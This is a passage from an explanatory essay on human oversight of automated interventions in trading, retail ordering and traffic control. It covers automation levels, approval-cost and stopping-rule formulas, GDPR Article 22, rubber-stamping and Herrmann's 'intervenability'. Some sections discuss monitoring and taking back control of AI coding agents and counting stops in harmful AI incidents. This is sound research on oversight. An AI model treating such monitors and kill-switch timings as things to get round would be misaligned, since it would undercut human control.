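# Human oversight of automated interventions in finance, supply chains and cities

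## What automated interventions are and why they are hard to oversee

An automated intervention is an action that software takes to change the course of a running system without waiting for a person. For example, software may halt trading in a share, order more stock from a supplier or hold a traffic light on green. People rarely notice these actions, but someone is still responsible for them. Oversight means approving an action before it happens, watching and correcting the software, or setting limits in advance on what it may do. This is hard partly because one intervention contains several decisions, which different people may make. It is also hard because people react to what the software does, so the software soon acts on conditions it helped to create.

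### Three ordinary cases

Under the Limit Up-Limit Down rules, software on US exchanges keeps the price of each listed share between two moving bands. The New York Stock Exchange describes the bands as a set percentage above and below a reference price, which is generally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the percentage as 5 per cent for shares priced above $3 in the first tier, which includes the largest companies. A first-tier share with a reference price of $25 may therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

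Suppose eager sellers push the best offer on any exchange down to $23.75. If buyers do not accept those offers and sellers do not withdraw them within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause under the LULD Plan. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, says in its guide *Guardrails for Market Volatility* that every other market must observe the pause. This gives buyers and sellers time to work out what is going on before an auction reopens trading.

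A retailer's software compares the stock on the shelves with the sales it forecasts, and when too little will be left, it calculates a quantity and sends an order. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a warehouse version in which one AI component determines that an item needs reordering and a second selects the supplier and schedules the transport, though conventional software or a clerk could also do the second step.

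In a city, detectors in the road surface measure a growing queue on a main street. A program lengthens the green light there, which leaves less green time for the side streets, and returns to the usual timing once the queue has cleared.

### Four decisions in one intervention

Each of these cases involves noticing a problem, choosing a response, carrying it out and returning to normal. A person or software can do any of these steps.

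In the share pause, software does nearly everything on the day. It detects that the price has stuck at the band and stops trading, and an automated auction then restarts it. If buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance, the listing exchange can extend the pause by five minutes and widen the range of prices the auction will accept. But the people who wrote the rules chose this response long before, without knowing which share would fall or why.

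A retailer can divide the work differently. Software detects the shortage and proposes ordering 400 cartons, a buyer agrees, the software places the order, and the buyer later decides when to stop the extra ordering. In a traffic control room, a person may be the first to notice a problem, such as an overturned lorry that the detectors beyond it register only as unusually light traffic. That person may then choose one of the software's prepared signal plans.

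Engineers have a standard vocabulary for such divisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Noticing a problem covers the first two. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system may gather data with no human help and still leave every choice to a person. For selecting actions, the paper uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had drawn up earlier with William Verplank. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without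 regard to the person.

Approval, which many writers call "human in the loop", is level 5 and means that software proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. Supervision, or "human on the loop", starts around level 6 and means that software acts while a person watches and may correct or stop it. If the person is distracted and doesn't respond, the action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

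Critics have long objected, fairly, that the scale has only one dimension, on which more automation must mean less human control. A buyer whose software drafts every order, shows the reasons for it and stops at a spending ceiling has more automation than a buyer with a paper ledger, and probably more control too. Parasuraman and his co-authors recognized that automation changes human work and does not simply remove it. The buyer who no longer writes orders must now judge orders written by somebody else's program.

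The four stages end once the action is under way, so the return to normal is easy to overlook. Herrmann focuses on this return, though he writes about people who intervene in automated processes, not software that intervenes by itself. In his example, a car is parking itself when the driver sees a group of small children coming. She halts the manoeuvre until they have passed, then lets the car finish. Or she takes the wheel for a while to keep the car off the soil around a tree. Herrmann counts both actions as interventions because they are temporary. The automated process resumes after a certain time or event, and the driver can see that it has, so she cannot forget to switch it back. Ending an automated intervention needs the same care. A trading pause that ends too early returns traders to the same panic, and a traffic signal plan that nobody cancels keeps giving side streets too little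 green time after the queue has gone.

### A loop between drivers and an app

In a coupled human-algorithm system, unlike the systems described so far, people and algorithms respond to each other, so each changes what the other does next.

Drivers using a routing app form such a system. Suppose two equal roads lead from A to B, and the first has a few more cars than usual. The app detects the slower traffic and shows the second road as quicker, so most drivers who then set out take the second road. The app keeps recommending that road for a while after it fills, because the travel times it uses are some minutes old. Once the data include the new queue, the app sends drivers back to the first road, which then fills too.

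Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, put this story into equations. Write *N*ᵢ for the number of cars on road *i* and τ for the age of the app's information:

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = \nu_{\text{in},i}\bigl[N_1(t-\tau),\,N_2(t-\tau)\bigr] - \nu_{\text{out}}\bigl[N_i(t)\bigr]$$

In the model, cars enter a road at a rate that depends on the traffic a time τ ago, and leave at a rate that depends on the traffic now. If the app shows that one road takes longer, and the difference equals the time needed to drive the road when it is empty, about 27 per cent of drivers take that road anyway.

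With fresh information, a small imbalance between the roads dies away. With somewhat older information, traffic swings from one road to the other, less each time, but beyond a critical delay each swing is larger than the last. Eventually one road holds so many cars that fewer leave than enter, nearly every new driver chooses the other road, and both jam. In the runs that Krall and colleagues plotted, cars arrived at about 85 per cent of the two roads' combined capacity, by the model's own formula, so the jam came from the age of the information rather than a lack of road space.

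Two remedies worked in the model, both a little odd. One is to show drivers an average over a longer period instead of the latest reading, which softens their reaction. Averaging also makes the information even older, though, and does harm if the data were nearly fresh to begin with. The other remedy is to withhold the information from some drivers.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found that routing apps can destabilise traffic even without stale data. In their model, apps respond instantly and redirect each driver at the next junction, and traffic on two parallel highways can then oscillate without ever settling. They propose restraining how fast drivers react by choosing how often the app updates its suggestions. Their result is compatible with Krall and colleagues' finding about stale data, because a road fills car by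 car, and even perfect data on current traffic leave out the cars that are just turning towards it. Whether traffic settles depends on how strongly drivers react compared with how long the road takes to show the effect.

The loop can also occur without human drivers. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes the same swing in a simulation where a planning program moved every trip it replanned onto the faster of two routes.

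These findings all come from models, which show that such a loop can become unstable and under what conditions, but not how often this happens on real roads. That frequency is hard to measure. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for studying society with the tools of physics, points out that navigation systems, online marketplaces and scoring systems all intervene at scale, often with no untreated group for comparison. Where nearly everyone drives by app, an official cannot easily tell whether a traffic jam would have formed without the apps.

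### Tight coupling and complex interaction

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more general account of such trouble after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, separates two properties of a system, which are its coupling and the kind of interaction between its parts. In a tightly coupled system, a process allows no delay, its steps come in a fixed order and there is little slack, so a failure in one part quickly brings down others. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute. Linear interactions follow a visible sequence, as on an assembly line. Complex interactions run through feedback loops, shared components and indirect readings, and small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw.

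A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when it fails, everyone understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow calls accidents in such systems "normal", meaning inescapable rather than frequent. He also applies the theory to banking and finance. He classifies systems more by judgement than by measurement, and proponents of the rival High Reliability Theory put more faith in training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. Perrow's distinctions are still useful for working out what makes a system hard to oversee.

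The combination of tight coupling and complex interaction also creates a dilemma about who should have control. Tight coupling calls for central control, because things move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But when interactions are complex, only the people close to the work can make sense of small failures that combine, so control also needs to be local. Perrow saw no clear way to have both central and local control without a massive and inefficient redesign.

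How tightly coupled an industry is can change, however. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when technology allowed separation rules and narrow lanes. A trading pause adds five minutes of slack to a market that otherwise has almost none. A retailer that empties its back room to save money removes slack from its supply chain.

Delay makes automated interventions hard to oversee because the person in charge sees the system as it was and learns late what her own correction has done. A buyer might mistakenly double an order because last week's delivery has not arrived yet. Such delays feed the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from retailers up to manufacturers. Some actions also cannot be corrected afterwards. If a city cancels a signal plan, the streets recover within the hour, but sending a lorry full of fresh fish back to the harbour achieves little.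 The reason to stop an action beforehand is therefore stronger when less of it can be undone.

Shared causes are harder to spot. Perrow lists "common-mode connections", where one component serves several others, among the features of a complex system. Suppose a retailer's ordering program and the alarm meant to catch its errors read the same sales feed. A fault in the feed then corrupts the order and also keeps the alarm from going off, even though the overseer thought the alarm was an independent check.

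### Four answers and five questions

Who, then, should decide when software intervenes? There are four main answers.

- A person should approve each important action before the software carries it out.
- Software should act by itself while a person supervises, with the power to stop it or to override it, which means replacing its decision with another.
- People should fix limits in advance, whether guardrails such as a maximum order or circuit breakers that pause or limit trading when prices move by a set amount, and let the rule decide on the day.
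- An institution that can see the whole system, such as a regulator or a city authority, should answer for how the parts behave together and have the power to act across them.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar scheme for overseeing AI in critical infrastructure. They would let software balance a power grid from millisecond to millisecond within preset safety constraints, have people supervise steady operation, and require approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring service. In a crisis, they want people "in command", setting goals, limits and the thresholds for escalation. They treat these modes as complements, and a system may need to switch between them. The scheme is sensible, but their argument is conceptual and does not specify who would notice when a switch is needed.

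The four answers disagree on five questions. The first is whether people can respond in time when many requests arrive together. If they can't, requests wait in a queue or are approved as a formality. The second is whether human overrides improve an algorithm's decisions. Supervision is worth little unless they do, at least in the cases that matter. The third is whether automatic interventions contain a disturbance or spread it, since a limit that protects one share or street may move the problem to another. The fourth is whether an overseer of one part can see problems that arise between parts. Those who favour an institution for the whole system think not. The fifth is whether shared control fails at the alert, at the override, or at the handover, when control passes from software to a person or back. Shared control is any division of one task between people and software in which both can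 affect the outcome.

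## The case for a person's approval before each important action

People who favour approval first argue that a mistaken order is easier to refuse than to undo. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar point in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. It says the most consequential oversight takes place while a system is running, when a person can still step in before its output takes effect.

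### What a person can add

A person may know something that the data leave out. A purchasing program works from past sales and current stock, and may have no record that the supplier's warehouse flooded last night. The EDPS points out that designers always assume certain operating conditions. Human judgement becomes essential when those conditions no longer hold, but the person needs enough time and workable controls to exercise it.

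A person can also refuse an unlawful or absurd action. Software might prepare a payment to a company that came under sanctions that morning, or order 40,000 umbrellas because a clerk typed an extra zero. A sensible company has a sanctions check and a maximum order quantity, which would catch these errors, but somebody must think of each rule beforehand, while a reviewer can object to a problem that no rule covers.

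Some decisions depend on value judgments that a rule cannot fully settle. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave an example on the institute's podcast. A developer of recruitment software sets a fairness threshold that requires the group with the lower selection rate to have at least 80 per cent of the other group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software suggests interviewing four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which fails the test, but the gap is a single person. Someone has to decide whether it matters. Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture replied that companies now start from their own goals and values and no longer leave such metrics to the technical team. That is probably an improvement, but a recruiter must still apply those goals to the seven people on the list.

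Finally, one can ask a person for reasons. Shah argued that people who apply for a bank loan expect someone at the bank to be accountable for the decision. A reviewer can be accountable only if she had a real choice. Otherwise she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a fault in the system.

### A purchase order and a payment

Suppose a chain of garden shops uses software to restock. In April the software calculates an order for 40,000 bags of compost at $4 each, or $160,000, when the usual order is 12,000 bags. The company requires a buyer's approval for any order over $50,000 or more than twice the usual quantity, so the software drafts the order but does not send it.

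The buyer sees the quantity, the price and the rule that triggered the review. Her screen also shows the stock in the shops, the deliveries on their way, and the sales forecast with its margin of error. With only the software's figures, she can do little more than repeat its calculation, so she rings two shop managers. They tell her that a landscaping firm bought 9,000 bags in one weekend for a single job. The software has treated this sale as the start of a trend, so she refuses the order.

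The supplier accepts orders until four o'clock the next day, so the request can wait until then. If the buyer has not answered by noon, the request goes to her deputy. If neither has answered by four, the software orders the usual 12,000 bags, which cost $48,000 and fall within its own limit.

Suppose the same company owes a builder $400,000 for a new shop, and the builder's bank details changed four days ago. Either fact triggers a review, since the company checks all payments above $30,000 and all payments to recently changed accounts. The reviewer sees the invoice, the contract, the surveyor's confirmation of the work, both account numbers and the name of the employee who entered the new one. She calls the builder on the number in the original contract, because a fraudster who supplied a false account may well have supplied a false phone number too.

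A second person then checks the payment. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with a high impact on individuals, such as the withdrawal of funds, and that there be a documented way to resolve disagreements. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, but the precaution suits companies just as well.

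If nobody answers the approval request, the builder may be annoyed and charge a late fee, but the company still has its $400,000.

Silence does not count as consent to the action under review in either case, though it would under supervision. But refusing by default can also do harm, such as when wages go unpaid because the reviewer is ill. The company therefore has to choose a fallback for each kind of action. It must also tie each approval to the exact amount and recipient, and get a new approval if either changes.

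### When approval pays

Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it. Without a review, the company expects to lose *p* × *L* per action. A review prevents a share *d* of that loss. Against this stand the cost of review and delay, *C*, and the expected value of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, *R*. Approval pays when

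$$p \times d \times L > C + R$$

Suppose 2 per cent of actions are bad and each bad action costs $100,000. Review and delay cost $250 per action. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the good actions, which are worth $5,000 each, so *R* is 0.98 × 0.01 × $5,000, or $49. The total cost of requiring approval is therefore $299 per action.

If the reviewer catches half of the bad actions, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,000, which is more than the review costs. If she catches only a tenth, the benefit is $200 and the company loses $99 per review on average. The break-even catch rate is about 15 per cent. The value of approval therefore depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, which many organisations never measure.

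By the same formula, with a catch rate of 50 per cent and the other figures unchanged, a review is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds $29,900. The garden company could lose all of a payment to a fraudster, so it reviews payments above roughly $29,900. A mistaken order is less costly because the company can sell some of the compost at a discount. If it would lose 60 per cent of the order's value, the threshold for reviewing orders rises to about $50,000. With a catch rate of 10 per cent, a review is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds $149,500.

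A good trigger raises *p* by selecting suspicious actions, such as payments to new accounts. If 10 per cent of the selected actions are bad, even the reviewer who catches only a tenth of the bad ones produces a benefit of $1,000 per review. But a trigger misses bad actions that don't look suspicious. For example, a fraudster who learns of the $30,000 limit will send an invoice for $29,000.

The formula can also help a company decide whether to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently catches half of the bad actions, together they catch three quarters, and the benefit rises from $1,000 to $1,500. The second reviewer is therefore worth up to $500, minus the money lost when she wrongly refuses good actions. But if both reviewers rely on the same forged invoice, they will probably make the same mistake, and the second review will add little.

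The inputs are often guesses, particularly *p* for rare disasters. An average also treats a loss that would bankrupt the company like any other loss, so a cautious company may review actions that risk such a loss even when the calculation favors skipping review. People who defend approval because someone should answer for decisions about others will not accept that a financial calculation settles the matter.

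### The law on solely automated decisions

European law gives this last view some support. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing connects the rule with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. Article 22 does not cover an order for compost, which is not a decision about a person.

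An organisation may still automate such a decision with the person's express consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where EU or national law authorises it, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which for decisions based on consent or a contract include at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

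Article 22 therefore does not require approval in every case. A bank can have an employee decide on each loan or, if an exception applies, let software decide and have an employee review the decision when a customer complains. These complaints come after the loan is refused, and only from customers who know they can complain.

Much depends on the word "solely", which the Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) takes to mean without meaningful human intervention. The authority's later guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, in its section on *Automated individual decision-making*, now has a similar test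 based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. On these readings, a bank cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every decision without reviewing it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, still finds that EU law deals too little with the quality of human oversight.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed new wording for it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. An early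 compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament would begin only once its members had agreed their own, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing wording remained in force in the meantime.

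### Rubber-stamping and its remedies

Critics of approval say that the reviewer soon becomes a rubber stamp. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. But employers often cause the problem. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override its choice, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees let notices through without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

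The EDPS paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues published in 2024. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the decision, and the authority to overrule it without fear of the consequences. She also needs what the researchers call "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to reduce the risk to the people affected. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of approvals has a reason to approve decisions regardless of that risk. These conditions are recommendations, not interpretations of the law. The paper also advises organisations to treat a system as if it ran by itself when their staff rely heavily on its suggestions.

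A token review can be worse than none. Laux notes that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can make flawed algorithms look legitimate.

One proposed remedy is to have the reviewer reach her own judgement before she sees the system's suggestion. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. A radiologist who records her own reading beforehand can at least compare it with the suggestion. The compost buyer could write down a quantity before she sees the software's 40,000. This takes longer, so the EDPS suggests it for tasks that are not urgent. It also helps only if the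 reviewer's own judgement is worth having, which experiments on overrides can test.

Another remedy is to send reviewers fewer cases. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight. A company can also raise its thresholds for approval and check only a sample of the smaller requests afterwards, so that they do not crowd out the large ones. The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may never be noticed. Sampling is therefore a poor way to check decisions to stop someone's benefits, though it is reasonable for orders of garden gloves.

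Audits can show whether reviewers agree with the software too readily. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the recommendations were bad. If only 2 per cent of a system's recommendations are bad, a perfect reviewer will agree with 98 per cent of them, which is only slightly less than a reviewer who approves everything.

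A better audit plants known errors among the real cases. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells screeners immediately whether they have found them. The garden company could mix false invoices with real ones, block payment on the false ones, and estimate *d* from the share the reviewer refuses. If she catches 10 out of 20, her true rate is probably between 30 and 70 per cent, well above the 15 per cent at which approval breaks even. If she catches 2, her true rate could be above or below 15 per cent, and the company needs more tests. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, or the estimate will be too high. If the rate stays below 15 per cent even after she has more time and fewer cases, the company should stop relying on her approval and control those payments another way.

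## The case for letting software act while a person supervises

A city with 500 sets of traffic lights, each with a 90-second cycle, runs through 20,000 cycles an hour. If a person had to approve the green times in every cycle and spent 20 seconds on each, the city would need about 111 people on duty at all times. Few of these decisions matter much individually, and the next cycle can correct a bad one, so paying people to approve them all would cost far more than it saved. People who favour supervision would let the software set the green times and have one or two operators watch for the occasional problem.

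### Sheridan's supervisor

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, who helped draw up the ten-level scale of automation, described it in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). The supervisor plans what the system should achieve, instructs the computer, monitors its work, detects when it has failed or finished, intervenes if necessary, and learns from what happened. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies this scheme to programmers who supervise AI coding agents and describes two loops between the stages. In the short loop, the supervisor intervenes, revises her instructions and resumes monitoring. In the long loop, she reflects on the finished job and plans the next one differently.

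Sheridan also divided the computer into two parts, one that communicates with the operator in terms she understands and another that controls the process from moment to moment. The second part often consists of many small computers, and its link to the first may be slow. In a city, the operator works with a central computer in the control room, and a controller at each junction handles the moment-to-moment control. The controllers react within seconds, while the operator may give only a few commands in a shift. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes Sheridan's 1992 definition, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information" from a computer that runs the process by itself.

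Supervision can also exist in name only. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the phrase "human on the loop" usually means only that a person could intervene, not that they must. It also distinguishes a loop that carries information from one that carries control. An operator with a wall of screens but no working controls has only the information loop, while Sheridan's supervisor has both.

### A traffic management centre

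Adaptive signal control starts with detectors, often wire loops buried in the road some distance before a junction. The software counts the cars that cross a loop and predicts when they will reach the stop line. Once the light turns green, cars leave a queue at a fairly steady rate, roughly one every two seconds in each lane. If *Q* cars are left over from the last cycle, *A* cars arrive during this one and the green lasts *g* seconds, the queue at the end of the green is about

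$$Q_{\text{next}} = \max\left(0,\; Q + A - \frac{g}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a one-lane main street gets 40 seconds of green per cycle, enough for 20 cars, and 24 cars start arriving each cycle. The first cycle leaves four cars behind. Systems such as SCOOT, which British researchers developed, change the timings by only a few seconds at a time so that one faulty reading cannot disrupt traffic. If the software adds four seconds of green each cycle, the street clears 22 cars in the second cycle, 24 in the third and 26 in the fourth. The leftover queue peaks at six cars and starts to shrink in the fourth cycle. By then the side street has lost 12 seconds of green per cycle, so the software must also monitor the queue there.

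The operator sees a map of the network with slow streets in red, a list of faulty detectors, the current signal plan for each junction and camera images. She cannot follow 500 junctions at once, so the software alerts her to unusual readings.

Suppose a water main bursts just beyond a junction and closes the main street. Cars back up over the detectors, and the software treats this as a long queue and gives the street more green. Each green sends more cars into the junction, where they get stuck and block the side street too. The operator gets an alert, turns a camera towards the junction and sees the water. She picks a prepared plan that gives the main street the shortest permitted green, holds traffic back at the two junctions before it and gives the side street more time. The controllers finish the current green and its safety interval before they switch to the plan. They also block any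 command, from the software or the operator, that would give green to two crossing streams of traffic.

While the manual plan is in force, the adaptive software keeps measuring traffic but does not control the lights. The plan has an end time, say 45 minutes ahead, which the operator can extend. When the street reopens, she withdraws the plan, and over several cycles the software moves to timings based on current traffic. Afterwards she notes that the alert came six minutes after the cars stopped moving, and her team makes the alert for that street more sensitive.

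Traffic suits human supervision because a camera shows at once whether cars are moving. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Sheridan designed his framework for physical systems with a clear ground truth. A buyer supervising a purchasing program may not learn for weeks whether an order was too large. The paper also argues that the more a process is automated, the less a person can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automation. It cites Peter Drucker's advice to managers to set goals and constraints beforehand, leave the work alone and judge the results afterwards. That works when a bad result is tolerable, but a city needs to know about the flooded junction promptly.

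### The stopping rule

An operator rarely has proof that something is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the software is doing harm that she could prevent. If she stops it and nothing was wrong, the city bears *C*<sub>f</sub>, the cost of a needless stop. If she lets it run and the harm is real, the city bears *C*<sub>m</sub>, the cost of a missed one. Stopping therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>f</sub>, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>m</sub>. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general principle for programs that classify cases, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The operator should accordingly stop the software when

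$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a needless stop costs 1 and a missed one costs 9, the threshold is 10 per cent.

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, get the same threshold for the shepherd boy in the fable. Six villagers each give up an hour's work, worth $10, to answer an alarm, so each alarm costs the village $60 whether or not there is a wolf. A wolf that takes three sheep costs it $600, which is $540 more than one the villagers chase away. The costs of a false alarm and a missed wolf are again in a ratio of 1 to 9, so the boy should shout if he thinks a wolf is at least 10 per cent likely. But as many as 90 per cent of his alarms might then be false, and the villagers in the story lost patience at about 67 per cent. An operator who follows the rule will also make many needless stops, and a manager who counts these against her will teach her to stop too late.

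The threshold has to depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which differs from place to place. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) show this in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using a model that estimates a patient's risk of ovarian cancer. A threshold of 31 per cent misclassified the fewest patients, but choosing it implies that a needless operation is as bad as a missed cancer. They judged that finding a cancer does 16 times as much good as a needless operation does harm, which lowers the threshold to 6 per cent. Similarly, a company that sells signal software cannot set one threshold for all its customers, because a needless stop does more harm in a city centre than in a suburb.

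Expected costs can also help a city decide whether a person or an automatic device should be responsible for stopping the software. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) propose comparing the two by how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what these errors cost and how common failures are. Suppose an operator misses 20 per cent of failures and stops the software in 2 per cent of normal cases, while an automatic cut-off misses 5 per cent of failures and stops it in 10 per cent of normal cases. If a missed failure costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the operator does better when fewer than about 5.6 per cent of cases are failures, provided that long quiet periods do not make her less attentive.

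*The Law of Stop* (2026) counts stops of any kind in 1,213 harmful AI incidents. People stopped the system in 17.6 per cent of the incidents involving systems with no agency, 22.9 per cent of those involving assistive systems and 31.7 per cent of those involving autonomous ones. The difference remained after the analysis allowed for the type of harm. Autonomy evidently does not make it impossible to stop a system, but nobody did so in about two thirds of the autonomous cases. A collection of harmful incidents also probably leaves out those that a supervisor prevented.

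### What waiting costs

The rule assumes that the operator must decide now, but often she can wait for another reading. Statisticians study this choice as "quickest change detection". Something changes at an unknown moment, and at each step an observer either declares the change or keeps looking. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the aim as minimizing the average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm acceptable. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows that if the penalty grows steadily with delay, the best policy is still to declare a change once its probability reaches a threshold. That threshold now also depends on the penalty for delay.

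Suppose the operator thinks that harm is 15 per cent likely, and that the losses are still 1 for an unnecessary stop and 9 for the harm. Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.85, and letting the software run has one of 1.35. But a camera will show in five minutes whether the harm is real. If the delay would add a loss of 2 when the harm is real, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, so she should wait. If the whole harm would become irreversible in those five minutes, waiting has an expected loss of 1.35, so she should stop the software at once. Waiting is better only if the loss added by the delay is below about 5.7. Five more minutes of badly timed green lights lengthen a queue that will eventually clear, but drivers in a tunnel fire may have only that long to get out.

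A late stop also prevents less harm. *C*<sub>m</sub> includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent, so if two thirds of the harm has already happened and is irreversible, *C*<sub>m</sub> falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The operator then needs stronger evidence to justify a stop than she did at the start.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) lists things that designers can measure and improve, including how quickly someone detects a failure, whether that person can override the system, and how long the kill switch (which cancels or blocks all activity at once) takes to work. If detection takes four minutes, the decision two and the switch one, the system stops after seven minutes, too late to prevent harm that becomes irreversible after five. The paper's formal result assumes that a failed output always does harm once the system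 carries it out. This is too pessimistic for a traffic light that wrongly turns green, but about right for a payment to a fraudster.

Recent errors should make a supervisor more suspicious. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, build this into a model of AI agents, which are systems, usually built on a large language model, that choose and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal. In simplified form, the rate of errors at time *t* is

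$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_k < t} \phi(t - t_k)$$

where μ is the ordinary rate, the *t*ₖ are the times of past errors, and φ is an increase that fades as an error recedes into the past. Suppose an agent ordinarily makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.5 to the rate, an increase that halves every hour. The rate is 0.6 just after an isolated error and about 0.16 three hours later. A supervisor who took control after the error might therefore keep it for a few hours.

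Yan and colleagues found that such a history helped to predict errors by coding agents in 78 held-out sessions, which contained 52 errors. They then simulated a policy that used the history to switch between human-directed work and autonomous AI. The policy scored better than keeping either arrangement throughout, even after they subtracted penalties for supervision and for each handover. They call the data analysis exploratory, and in the simulations they assumed that the supervisor notices errors promptly and that her checking makes later errors less likely. The numbers do not apply to traffic lights, but a broken detector can also cause a run of bad decisions, and an operator would be unwise to return control to the software before someone has repaired the detector.

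### Limited corrections instead of an emergency stop

An operator who can only shut the whole system down will hesitate, because restarting it is slow and costly. Herrmann argues that people then tend to let a faulty process run or find an unofficial way around it. He wants designers to offer a third option, "intervenability", which lets people make temporary corrections, like the driver's in his parking example, while the system stays active in the background. He and Albrecht Schmidt proposed interfaces for such corrections in 2017. His clearest example is the emergency brake assistant in a lorry, which may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers therefore switch it off and later forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would prevent this.

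The stopping rule supports Herrmann here, though he does not use it. Suppose the operator fears 9 units of harm, and needlessly shutting down adaptive control across the city would do just as much. She should then shut it down only if the feared harm is more than 50 per cent likely. A needless ten-minute correction at one junction might do 1 unit of harm, so she could justify it at 10 per cent, or at about 14 per cent if it would prevent only two thirds of the feared harm. She can therefore make the smaller correction earlier and on weaker evidence.

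Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require. The traffic examples below follow his six levels.

| Level | What the supervisor does | Example in a traffic centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation for a while | Keeps the current green times for ten minutes while a procession passes |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control | Changes the lights by hand around an accident |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Tells the software to ignore a broken detector |
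| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Tries a longer maximum green for one rush hour |
| 5 | Sets a change for a future period | Schedules a plan for Saturday's football match |
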